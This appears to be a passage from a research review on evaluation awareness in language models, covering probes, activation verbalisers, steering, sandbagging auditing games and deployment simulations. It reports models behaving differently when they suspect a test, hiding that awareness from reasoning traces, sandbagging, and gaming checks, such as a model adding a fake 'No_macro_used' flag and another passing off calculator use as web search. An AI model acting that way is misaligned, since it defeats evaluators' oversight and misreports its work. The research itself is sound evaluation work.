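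Sentences inserted about a third of the way through had almost no effect on any of the four sets, and removing mentions caused only small shifts. In unedited runs, answers differed by at most 3.7 percentage points between runs that mentioned a test and runs that didn't. On the scenarios that tempted models to misbehave, results were flat for every model. The averages hide some large individual shifts. GPT-OSS-120b moved 26 points towards left-leaning political answers, while other models became more noncommittal.

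Fan and colleagues put a fixed sentence about evaluation at the start of 17 open models' reasoning. The models were answering harmful requests wrapped in a jailbreak, a role-play designed to get past their refusals. The share of safe responses rose by an average of 33 percentage points. For QwQ-32B, it rose from 9% to 96% in the detailed results, though the abstract gives 98%. For DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, it rose only from 1% to 8%.

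| Experiment | Models | What the researchers measured | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research and OpenAI | o3 | Covert actions | Removed or inserted reasoning that the model itself had written | 13.2% to 24.2% after removal; 24.5% to 18.6% after insertion |
| Knecht and colleagues | Eight open models | Answers on safety, alignment, morals and politics | Inserted stock sentences, or had the model rewrite its reasoning | Mostly small shifts |
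| Fan and colleagues | 17 open models | Safe responses to jailbreak prompts | Began the reasoning with one fixed sentence | 33 points safer on average |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the wording of the inserted text. In the 2025 study, the inserted sentence has the model reason that the user is "evaluating my safety and testing my boundaries", and the next sentence begins "So I should". This wording reveals what the test is about and leads straight into a decision. The study compared the edited traces only with unedited ones, so it can't separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of a reminder about safety.

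*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* suggests that the kind of test a model describes in its reasoning is important. Qwen3-32B's reasoning sometimes described a test of its ability to follow instructions and sometimes a test of its boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning described a test of ability. A single count of test awareness would combine the two, although they predict opposite behaviour. Similarly, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model what a test was about mattered more than telling it that there was one.

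The position of the sentence also matters. When Knecht and colleagues moved their sentence to the start of the reasoning, political answers became 11.3 points more noncommittal. The same sentence had almost no effect when placed a third of the way through. They infer that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. If so, many of the mentions that evaluators count come too late to affect the answer.

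The studies also differed in how much the models could improve. With the jailbreak, most models initially gave mainly unsafe responses. In the resampling study, the models already behaved well on most of the safety and alignment questions, so recognising a test could hardly make them look better. Knecht and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which makes their null result on alignment less reassuring. Their questions also called for an answer or a choice, while o3 had tasks in which it could act.

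The two studies of open models disagree less about individual models than their averages suggest. QwQ-32B showed the largest effect in the 2025 study, and a related model, Qwen3-32B, accounts for most of the safety effect in the resampling study. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 showed little effect in either. Stated awareness seems to affect some models a lot and others hardly at all, so an average depends heavily on which models the researchers included.

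Evaluators cannot apply the figures from these experiments to the next model. They would have to repeat the experiment on that model, preferably with passages from the model's own reasoning and with control edits. For a closed model, they can do this only if the developer allows it. The disagreement between the studies is a better argument for letting evaluators edit reasoning traces than any single result is.

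### When the trace doesn't mention the test

All of this depends on the model writing about the test, and UK AISI's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 suggests how quickly that can change. When UK AISI asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these results from Anthropic's system card.

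For Opus 4.5, the rate of unprompted mentions was close to the rate found by asking the model. For Opus 4.6, the unprompted rate was about a twentieth of the rate found by asking. Someone who had only the traces would have concluded that test awareness fell by almost four-fifths between the two releases.

The 45.5% isn't the true rate either, because the question may make the model think of a test, and an answer given afterwards doesn't show that the model had recognised the test while it was working. If the two figures for each model are rough bounds, awareness was between 11.0% and 12.5% in Opus 4.5 but could have been between 2.3% and 45.5% in Opus 4.6, a range that traces alone can't narrow.

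How often a model mentions testing can also depend on the prompt's wording, so a low count may reflect the prompt more than the model. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open models it surveyed stated almost no awareness of being tested in scenarios that tempt an AI agent to misbehave. Removing instructions that encouraged reflection eliminated stated awareness even in capable models.

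Signs of a test may affect a model's behavior even if its reasoning trace never mentions them, as the study of prompt cues described earlier suggests. Donnelly and colleagues cite related work by Deckenbach and colleagues, which suggests that models that know how evaluations work may behave more safely even when they never mention an evaluation.

When a model doesn't mention a test, evaluators normally can't check whether it recognised the test. To make this possible, Donnelly and colleagues built a "model organism", a model deliberately given some property so that researchers can study it. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a fictional family of models that add a particular symbol to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep using the symbol while leaving evaluation out of its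 reasoning. Researchers can therefore use the symbol to identify when the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so in its reasoning.

The result is clearest on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. When the prompt identified the model as a member of the fictional family, it added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers, but its reasoning described the material as a test question in only 17% of cases, about half as often as the original model's did. When the prompt also stated that this was not an evaluation, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every benchmark where the researchers tried this, so the model was responding to more than the format of the questions.

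The model recognised exams far better than safety tests, though. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it used the symbol only 5% of the time, whereas the original model voiced suspicion about the purpose of those requests 14% of the time. In tasks that required tools, it almost never used the symbol. The researchers also note that the symbol is itself a kind of statement, so the awareness isn't completely hidden.

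The makers of this one model trained it to behave this way, so the result doesn't show how often other models do the same. It does show that a model can recognise a test and respond to it in its output without mentioning testing in its reasoning. Methods that read the model's activations didn't reliably detect the recognition either.

Traces can also mislead in the opposite direction, when a model reasons towards one action and then takes another. Fan and colleagues looked at cases where models had recognised an evaluation and their reasoning leaned towards refusing a harmful request. On average, 36.8% of the responses were still unsafe. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 94.4%, so an evaluator who read only its reasoning would have thought it much safer than it was. This high rate may also explain why adding a sentence to R1's reasoning made so little difference.

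### How training makes traces less informative

Traces may become less useful if the grader sees the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, because training then favours whatever reasoning the grader scores highly. A grader that sees only the final output does not directly reward reasoning that looks good. If traces that mention being tested get lower scores, for example, such remarks will become rarer, but the model may still recognise tests as often as before, because the penalty applies to the remarks and not necessarily to the recognition. Evaluators reading the traces would then miss more of the cases in which the model recognised a test.

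This can happen without the developer intending it. Anthropic has disclosed that pressure on the reasoning affected 8% of training episodes. That percentage doesn't show how much less informative the traces became, which depends on the kinds of reasoning that earned higher scores. Even a small share of episodes could matter a lot if the grader consistently penalised the remarks that evaluators look for, while a larger share might matter little if the scores depended on something else.

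OpenAI has reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that the model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Pressure during training could cause such a decline. So could greater capability, because a more capable model can do more of a task without writing out the steps, and it may not need to write that something is a test if this is obvious.

Hobbhahn worries that any method of reducing test awareness might only make it less visible. His own project shows that the outcome is hard to predict. Before one stage of o3's alignment training, the researchers discarded all the examples in which the model had reasoned about being evaluated, but it still mentioned being evaluated more often during the training that followed. In other cases, such remarks may disappear without anyone trying to remove them.

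An evaluator who receives raw reasoning traces also needs to know how the developer treated the model's reasoning in training, especially whether any grader or filter could see it and at what stage. Checkpoints from before and after that stage would help too. If mentions of testing drop sharply from the earlier checkpoint to the later one, but the model still identifies tests just as well when asked, the evaluator has good reason to stop relying on the number of mentions.

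## What does access to a model's internal activations add?

When a model stops mentioning tests, evaluators can still look in its activations for signs that it recognizes one. They can use probes or newer tools that turn activations into text.

### How to build a probe

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers. They worked in four steps:

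1. They wrote pairs of prompts, one pointing to a test and the other to real use. In the set that worked best overall, each prompt asked the model whether it knew it was undergoing an evaluation, and the two versions differed only in the answer that followed, yes or no.
2. They ran the model on both versions and recorded its activations.
3. They averaged the activations for each version and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that points from "real use" towards "test".
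4. They measured how far new text lay along this direction, and set a threshold above which text counted as test-like.

In symbols, if a stands for the activations at one word and d for the direction,

d = average(a in test prompts) − average(a in real-use prompts)

score = (a₁ · d + a₂ · d + … + a_T · d) / T

where T is the number of words in the text, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products.

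The researchers did this for six sets of prompts and every layer, which gave them 480 probes. The experiments took about 40 hours on one graphics processor. They chose a probe from layer 23 and compared it with cruder methods on questions about whether a model is in testing or in use. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5. Prompt length alone scored 0.58, and a random direction 0.52. A probe trained on yes and no answers without any context scored 0.68, so some of the layer 23 probe's apparent success may come from the difference between "yes" and "no".

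Nguyen and colleagues also used these questions to choose the layer and the threshold, so the 0.82 somewhat overstates the probe's performance. A fairer check uses material that wasn't used to build the probe. On requests from real users, the probe sometimes mistook maths questions for tests, presumably because they resemble benchmark questions.

The group then ran the probe on four existing sets of deception tests. The probe classified all the prompts in an insider-trading set as test-like, 94% of those in a sandbagging set and 81% of those in a role-playing set, but only 37% in a set called AI Liar, whose scenarios are shorter and closer to real situations. An evaluator could use these scores to find unconvincing tests and rewrite them before relying on the results. The scores don't show that the model would behave differently on the prompts the probe flagged.

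### How many flags are wrong?

Suppose an evaluator runs a probe over 10,000 transcripts, and the model recognised the test in 200 of them. The probe catches 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,800. The evaluator gets 180 true flags and 98 false ones, so about a third of the flags are wrong. The probe also misses 20 real cases. If the model had recognised the test in only 20 transcripts, the same probe would give 18 true flags and about 100 false ones.

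The overall rate is easier to recover than the individual cases. An evaluator who knows the probe's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (share of real cases caught − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (2.78% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 2%, the true rate. But to learn those error rates, the evaluator needs transcripts for which somebody already knows whether the model recognised the test.

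Researchers don't have such transcripts for ordinary models, so they usually label each transcript by its source, as a test or as real use. Donnelly and colleagues point out that this label doesn't show whether the model thought it was being tested. A model may take a benchmark question for an ordinary request, and real users sometimes test models with jailbreaks. Asking the model doesn't settle the matter, because the question changes the input. A probe can therefore score well at separating tests from real use but still be poor at identifying which tests the model recognised.

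### Unverbalised awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on a tool that describes activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how the company trains the tool, which consists of two modified copies of the model. One copy, the activation verbaliser, writes a description of an activation. The other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Anthropic trains the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. This favours informative descriptions, but nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, because nobody knows independently what the activation encodes.

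Anthropic applied the verbaliser to automated audits, in which another model plays the user and tries to draw out bad behaviour. The researchers discarded audits that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. In the rest, they used the verbaliser to describe the activation at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before each reply, where the model often stores information about what it is going to write. A grading model checked these descriptions for statements such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation". To measure verbalised awareness, a grader read the replies in context.

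The researchers found awareness in 7.6% of the model's replies and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. Apollo Research reports that the awareness was unverbalised in 6.5% of replies and verbalised in 0.8%. These two figures don't quite add up to 7.6%, perhaps because some replies showed both kinds. An evaluator who had only the model's text would have missed most of what the verbaliser found.

These percentages are shares of turns. When Anthropic counted whole conversations instead, 28.7% contained at least one turn with unverbalised awareness. The per-conversation figure is probably more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust a test, because a model that suspects a test early in a conversation may act on the suspicion later.

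As a control, Anthropic ran the same procedure on about 2,700 turns from its staff's use of Claude Code and found unverbalised awareness in seven (0.3%). If the verbaliser made mistakes equally often in the audits, they would explain very little of the 6.5%. But the audits were far more dramatic than everyday programming, and Anthropic acknowledges that false positives could be more common when the stakes are higher. Real conversations about equally dramatic matters would make a better control.

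Anthropic also built a probe from prompts with and without an explicit statement that the situation was a test. The company calls the probe "somewhat noisy", and its scores correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's results. Two methods meant to measure the same thing can't both be reliable if they mostly disagree, so Anthropic put more trust in transcripts that both flagged.

In one of these, the model played a shopping assistant for a darknet marketplace, and a simulated user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and reasoned about nuclear proliferation without mentioning a test. The verbaliser described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". This is hard to interpret because it is a reasonable description of the scene itself. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model, so it might have inferred from the details of the scene that this was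 a test, whether or not the model had.

The 16% figure that Apollo Research also cites comes from a different test, in which Anthropic checked whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files. The descriptions showed signs of test awareness 16% of the time, though Claude never mentioned it. They showed such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations from users who had let Anthropic train on their data. The 16% applies only to the destructive-action test, and the spread between these settings suggests that a single rate for Claude wouldn't be very informative.

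The verbaliser's descriptions can also be false. One referred to a phrase about a white jacket that did not appear in the text. Anyone can catch an invented detail like that by reading the transcript, but a similar mistake about a model's private reasoning would be much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool also takes too much compute to run on every word of a long transcript, because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation.

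Activations can reveal more than whether a model recognises a test. During training, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros, which are small automated scripts. The model used them anyway and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". Its text never mentioned grading, but the verbaliser's descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and to a trick for getting past its checks. This is a useful lead for an investigator, but Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning about a grader caused the behaviour.

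### Steering a model away from test awareness

To find out whether a representation of a test affects behaviour, an evaluator can weaken it and run the test again. The evaluator finds a direction in the same way as for a probe. While the model works on the test, the evaluator then subtracts a small multiple of that direction from its activations:

a′ = a − α × d

Here α sets the strength of the change. The evaluator compares the steered model's behaviour with the unsteered model's. Any disturbance to the activations might change behaviour, so the evaluator also needs to steer along directions unrelated to tests.

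Anthropic tried steering Claude Opus 4.6 along four directions. The one that mattered most came from a pair of sentences. One described the assistant as an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation, and the other described it as an AI having a conversation with a user. Anthropic used pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it as controls. It kept the steering strength at a tenth of the typical size of the model's activations because stronger steering began to produce garbled or otherwise strange output.

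Weakening the test-versus-conversation direction reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the automated audits. The model became more willing to help with misuse and to follow system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model) that were harmful. With this steering, Opus 4.6 behaved worse than unsteered Opus 4.5 but better than unsteered Sonnet 4.5. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects.

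In more targeted tests, rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes stayed near zero however Anthropic steered the model. Steering didn't change its scores on two sets of biology questions either, even when Anthropic also weakened directions associated with refusal. This is some evidence that the model wasn't sandbagging on those questions, though they weren't the dangerous-capability tests that Anthropic's safety policy requires.

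Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview with new directions for recognising a test, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Weakening any of the three produced moderately more misaligned behaviour, again mostly help with misuse. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. Anthropic later reported that signs of test awareness in Opus 4.8 also seemed to have "only modest behavioral effects".

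The most obvious explanation is that test awareness makes these models look slightly safer than they are. Anthropic suggests another for Opus 4.6, which is that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, including in real use. In that case, steering would remove a safeguard that works after release, and the steered model would behave worse than the one customers get. An evaluator could check this by applying the same steering to genuine attempts at misuse. If the model became more helpful there too, evaluators could learn little from the original result about how misleading the test was.

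The controls, which steer along the train directions, show how the model responds to an arbitrary disturbance. They can't show whether the "test" direction also represents related ideas, such as "this user is up to something", because contrived tests and suspicious users tend to appear together.

### Awareness that survives steering

Steering can also suppress too little of a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic checked this in its blackmail test with an activation oracle, a version of a model that answers questions about another model's activations. It sampled 50 points in each transcript and counted the model as aware if the oracle's answer for any of them mentioned a test. By this measure, unverbalised awareness was very common before steering and still fairly common afterwards, although verbalised awareness had almost disappeared.

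Under that counting rule, if each reading had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of transcripts without any awareness would count as aware, so the absolute rates may be too high. The drop after steering is more informative because Anthropic used the same rule before and after.

If the remaining awareness is real, steering suppressed the model's remarks about being tested more than its recognition of the test. An evaluator who judged steering by reading traces would then overestimate how well it worked. The near-zero blackmail rate under steering would also be less reassuring, since the model may still have recognised the scenario as a test.

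Researchers can test steering on a model whose behaviour shows whether it is treating a situation as an evaluation. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code that state what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in ordinary use. The model also treats any contact with a certain fictional company as an evaluation. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Hua's team showed that steering the model towards real use reduced its test-only behaviour. So steering can make a model act more as it would after release, at least when the difference is a simple habit that researchers trained into it.

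Donnelly and colleagues used one of Hua's directions to steer their own model, which adds a symbol to its answers when it classifies a prompt as an evaluation. They compared this with simply stating in the prompt that it was not an evaluation.

| Material | Symbol rate without intervention | After steering towards real use | After a statement that this is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
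| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors) | 99.9% | 79.1% | 0.5% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real users' chats) | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Steering almost eliminated the symbol where it was already rare, but the model still used it for nine in ten exam questions. Steering seems to work least well where the signs of a test are most obvious. The statement in the prompt worked everywhere, but evaluators can't rely on it with a capable model because the model may not treat the statement as true.

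### Awareness that survives a clean trace

Researchers can also use models like Hua's to measure how much test-dependent behaviour remains after every mention of a test is removed from the reasoning. A researcher at UK AISI did this with the simplest of Hua's models, which used type hints about 70% of the time when the prompt announced an evaluation and 12% of the time when it announced real use. Nearly all the extra type hints came with explicit remarks about the evaluation. The researcher removed these remarks by having the model rewrite its reasoning, as Knecht and colleagues did, but the model still used type hints about half the time.

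The researcher suggests that the evaluation may influence the model through reasoning that doesn't mention it, such as reasoning that dwells on professional coding standards. If so, an evaluator could remove every reference to testing from a trace and still leave in the considerations that the test prompted. The experiment was small, and modest changes to the prompts' wording greatly weakened the effect.

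Montoya, Haskins and Adams ran a similar experiment in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper. Their main model, a version of Nvidia's Nemotron, also used type hints more often in evaluations than in real use. After they rewrote its reasoning until they could detect no mention of an evaluation, a gap of 7.0 percentage points remained. In a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points.

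They then tested probes on the rewritten runs. They had trained the probes only on material unrelated to programming, so the probes couldn't have learned what coding tests look like. The AUROC was 0.81 for the Nemotron model but only 0.71 for the Qwen model, even though the Qwen model's behaviour depended far more on the context. A probe's AUROC therefore doesn't show how much awareness affects a model's behaviour.

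These probes had to tell evaluation contexts from real-use contexts. Donnelly and colleagues set a harder task: predicting which individual prompts would make their model add its symbol. They tried ten probes and took the median AUROC across four sets of prompts. The best probe reached 0.66. Probes built from paired prompts, including one based on Anthropic's pairs, scored between 0.45 and 0.56, which is about as good as guessing. The best readout from an activation oracle reached 0.63. The best method overall reached only 0.72. It was the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into words that the model is disposed to produce.

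A probe based on Hua's prompts scored 0.93 on BBH but 0.48 on real users' chats. The high BBH score may have come from the prompts' wording, since every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97. An evaluator who had checked the probe only on BBH would have trusted it, though it may have learned nothing about test awareness.

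The study may understate what evaluators could do. The researchers built every method on the original model and applied it to the retrained one, whereas an evaluator with access to activations could build a probe on the model being tested. They also took their readings before the model had written the symbol, so in some cases it may not yet have recognised the test. But the model responded mostly to obvious cues, which should have made the task easier. The results show that evaluators shouldn't assume a probe that works on one kind of test will work on another, but they don't show that probes can't work.

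### What auditing games show

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and other investigators try to find it. Because the organisers know what the flaw is, the game tests whether access helps people reach the right conclusion, unlike the experiments above. In a 2025 game that Marks and colleagues ran, teams with the model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only prompt it and read its answers did not.

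The result supports giving evaluators deeper access, but it can't show how much the activations contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. In Anthropic's earlier experiments with such games, tools for reading a model's internals worked by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour to the data that caused it. An outside evaluator who receives activations but no training data may not repeat that success.

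Anthropic later tested the verbaliser without the training data, on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motivation behind dozens of strange habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. An auditor discovered the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with the verbaliser and in less than 3% without it, even with other tools for reading the model's internals. The activations helped, but most attempts still failed, and Anthropic treats the test as a simplified version of the real problem.

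UK AISI ran a game in which one team trained models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and a second team of investigators tried to tell which models were doing so. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025) describes the game and covers ten detection methods. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that the investigators classified only one of five models correctly in the first phase.

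Black-box methods failed against some of the models. The team that hid the sandbagging had used imitative training, and the investigators found no sign of the sandbagging by reading transcripts, varying prompts or posing as different kinds of user. Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but they also raised false alarms over unrelated, distracting behaviours. The investigators had trouble interpreting and calibrating the scores, so they had no good way to tell the correct results from the false alarms.

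After the game, the researchers repeated the analysis knowing which models had been sandbagging. In one of those models, probes now detected deception across many tasks and did much better than the black-box methods, so the activations had contained a useful signal during the game. An outside evaluator examining a new model lacks this ground truth. Without known cases to check a probe against, the evaluator may not know when to believe it.

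The most effective detection method was further training on tasks like those in the test. This is probably because a sandbagging model already has the skill it appears to lack, so it can improve quickly when trained to succeed. For detecting sandbagging, permission to fine-tune a model may therefore be more useful to an evaluator than permission to read its activations. An important limitation is that one team in the game trained the models directly to sandbag. Sandbagging that emerged without such training might be easier or harder to detect.

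### Could outsiders use these tools without the weights?

An evaluator could build a probe without holding a copy of the model by sending paired prompts to the developer's servers. The servers could return the activations, or fit the probe and return only scores. To steer the model, the evaluator could send the pairs and a steering strength, and the servers could adjust the activations as the model runs. This is roughly what Apollo Research means by a steerable endpoint. Anthropic already lets the public use its verbaliser on several open models through the website Neuronpedia. This shows that the tool can work remotely, but because those models' weights are public, it doesn't address what a developer might lose by exposing a closed model.

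An interface is useful only if evaluators can supply their own pairs, choose the layers and steering strength, and run their own controls. A developer might instead offer a single switch that weakens "test awareness" using a direction its staff chose. In Anthropic's work on Opus 4.6, only one of four plausible directions had much effect, so someone with access to one of the other three would have concluded that test awareness hardly mattered. Evaluators would also need many unsteered runs for comparison, which takes time even if building the probes doesn't.

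Verbalisers are harder to share. Training one means running reinforcement learning on two copies of the model, so an outside evaluator would almost certainly have to use the developer's verbaliser. The evaluator could still check it by putting known facts into prompts and counting how often its descriptions get them wrong. This would roughly measure how often its descriptions contain invented details, but not how often they are wrong about whether the model suspects a test.

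Some of the most important information comes from outside the model, in transcripts of real use. Anthropic could judge its figures for Mythos Preview only because it had run the same tool on its staff's own conversations and found awareness in 0.3% of turns. An outsider with full access to the activations but no such transcripts would have nothing to compare the 6.5% with.

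## What does data from real use add?

Records of real use, also called deployment data, can come from a developer's customers or its own staff. Evaluators can use these records to build tests that resemble real use, to check whether a model can tell those tests from real use, and to look directly for bad behaviour. Searching the records involves no test for the model to detect.

More realistic tests guard against both overestimating and underestimating how well a model behaves. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, but Li and colleagues point out that it may also behave badly because it recognises a simulation, where its actions have no consequences.

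### UK AISI's imitation of its own workplace

UK AISI didn't need a developer's records for its study of research sabotage, because its own staff use Claude Code. Souly and colleagues logged the requests the program sent to Anthropic and reconstructed the working sessions from them. They also used the requests to work out which tools Claude Code gives the model and how it handles long conversations, and they built an imitation of the program for their tests.

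They started from Petri, an open-source tool for running simulated tests of this kind. The standard version often gave itself away with suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. The researchers then compared three sets of transcripts:

| Transcripts | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Staff sessions | Real | Real |
| Replayed sessions | Summarised from a real session | Simulated |
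| Sabotage scenarios | Invented | Simulated |

Staff sessions and replayed ones involve the same tasks, so comparing them shows how convincing the environment is. The best model, the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5, correctly told them apart only 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios remained recognisable as tests in the improved environment, but Sonnet 4.5 rated them less test-like than the standard Petri versions 74% of the time.

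The models also made more unprompted remarks about testing during safety research than during ordinary research, such as improving a model's maths. When they couldn't reason first, the rate of these remarks fell from 17.1% to 12.7% for Opus 4.5 and from 36.3% to 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. The rates include passing and hypothetical mentions, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 made no such remarks, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

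Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few transcripts. The researchers read some of these and judged them all to be false alarms. In most, the model had given a reasonable justification for a choice that wasn't the best one.

This is some evidence that the models don't sabotage safety research, but it has important limits. The researchers had no confirmed cases to tune the grader with, so they don't know how much it misses. They also tried a limited set of scenarios, and a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

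UK AISI has since added a test that partly addresses this last problem. It inserts invented reasoning and actions that begin an act of sabotage, then observes whether the model continues. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, that model continued 1% of the time, Opus 4.7 never did, and Mythos Preview did 7% of the time. The test doesn't show whether a model would start the sabotage itself.

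The same system card suggests that the 62% figure is already out of date. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview both distinguished real sessions from reproductions of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, and Opus 4.7 did so with 68%. Newer models can detect an imitation that fooled the models of 2025, so evaluators would have to keep improving it.

### Awareness that comes from the task

Souly and colleagues distinguish two sources of evaluation awareness. Environment-driven awareness comes from the model's surroundings, such as a user who doesn't write like a person or a command that returns an implausible result. Making these details more realistic can reduce it. Task-driven awareness comes from what the model is asked to do.

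Suppose someone asks a model to choose the system that will monitor it for misbehaviour. Companies probably don't yet give models many tasks like this, so a well-informed model has reason to suspect a test, however convincing the files and messages look. When the Claude models explained why they took the sabotage scenarios for tests, they often cited the high stakes and sensitivity of the work. If an evaluator lowered the stakes, the test would no longer cover the situation of concern.

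When a task itself makes a model suspect a test, its behaviour can still be a reasonable guide to real use, because the same task would make it suspicious there too. This is most likely to hold the first time a company really gives the model such a task. By the hundredth time, the work may have become routine, and the model may have seen evidence that its actions have real effects. A model that behaved well only because it suspected a test could then start to behave differently.

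### Tests that start from real transcripts

Developers can go further than UK AISI did, because they can place a model in the middle of a real conversation instead of recreating one from a summary. Anthropic began some of its automated audits of Opus 4.8 with a real Claude Code session from the company's staff. An investigating model then added a few invented turns, using a sandbox where code actually ran.

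To see whether this helped, Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 at the end of each transcript how likely it was to be synthetic. The model easily distinguished fully simulated audits from 89 real sessions, but had more trouble with audits that continued a real session. Anthropic was concerned that the fully simulated audits were so easy to detect, because they are its best tool for predicting behaviour in many high-stakes settings and it had worked unusually hard to make them realistic. It suspects that text written by models contains subtle clues of style and plot that are hard to remove.

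Anthropic is also cautious about the better result. Almost all the text in those transcripts was real, which may have outweighed the few synthetic turns when the model judged the transcripts. A malicious model could also have pretended not to notice the difference.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a larger effort at OpenAI. The method has four steps:

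1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds with automated graders.
4. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tested evaluation awareness with GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work, gives the 5.1% figure below, and the rest come from the paper:

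| Sign of awareness in GPT-5.2 | Real use | Simulated use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls the transcript a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests |
| Reasoning discusses oversight | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.84% to 76% |

The model mostly recognised the traditional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It also mistook some real conversations for tests, largely when users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

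The comparison was easy in one respect, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that contained its own replies. Before a release, the new model has to continue an older model's conversations, and it might detect that the earlier replies aren't in its own style. The close match between real and simulated use therefore doesn't show that a new model would be as unlikely to detect the test.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts on the same categories. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model.

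The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service. They revised their method after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results they were trying to predict.

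Coding agents are harder to simulate than chat because an agent reads and changes files and may contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions of its own staff's work with Codex, its coding agent. The second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. With these resources, a judge shown a real and a simulated continuation chose the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, the judge chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

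### What insiders can do that outsiders can't

Everything that made OpenAI's simulated tools convincing came from inside the company. UK AISI built its reproductions from summaries of its own staff's sessions, and recent Claude models recognise them fairly often. The two results aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI used different models and simulated only the end of each session, but they suggest that good records improve realism more than careful imitation can.

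OpenAI acknowledges that developers have better access to representative conversations than outside auditors do. To measure the difference, Williams and colleagues repeated their method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to publish. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

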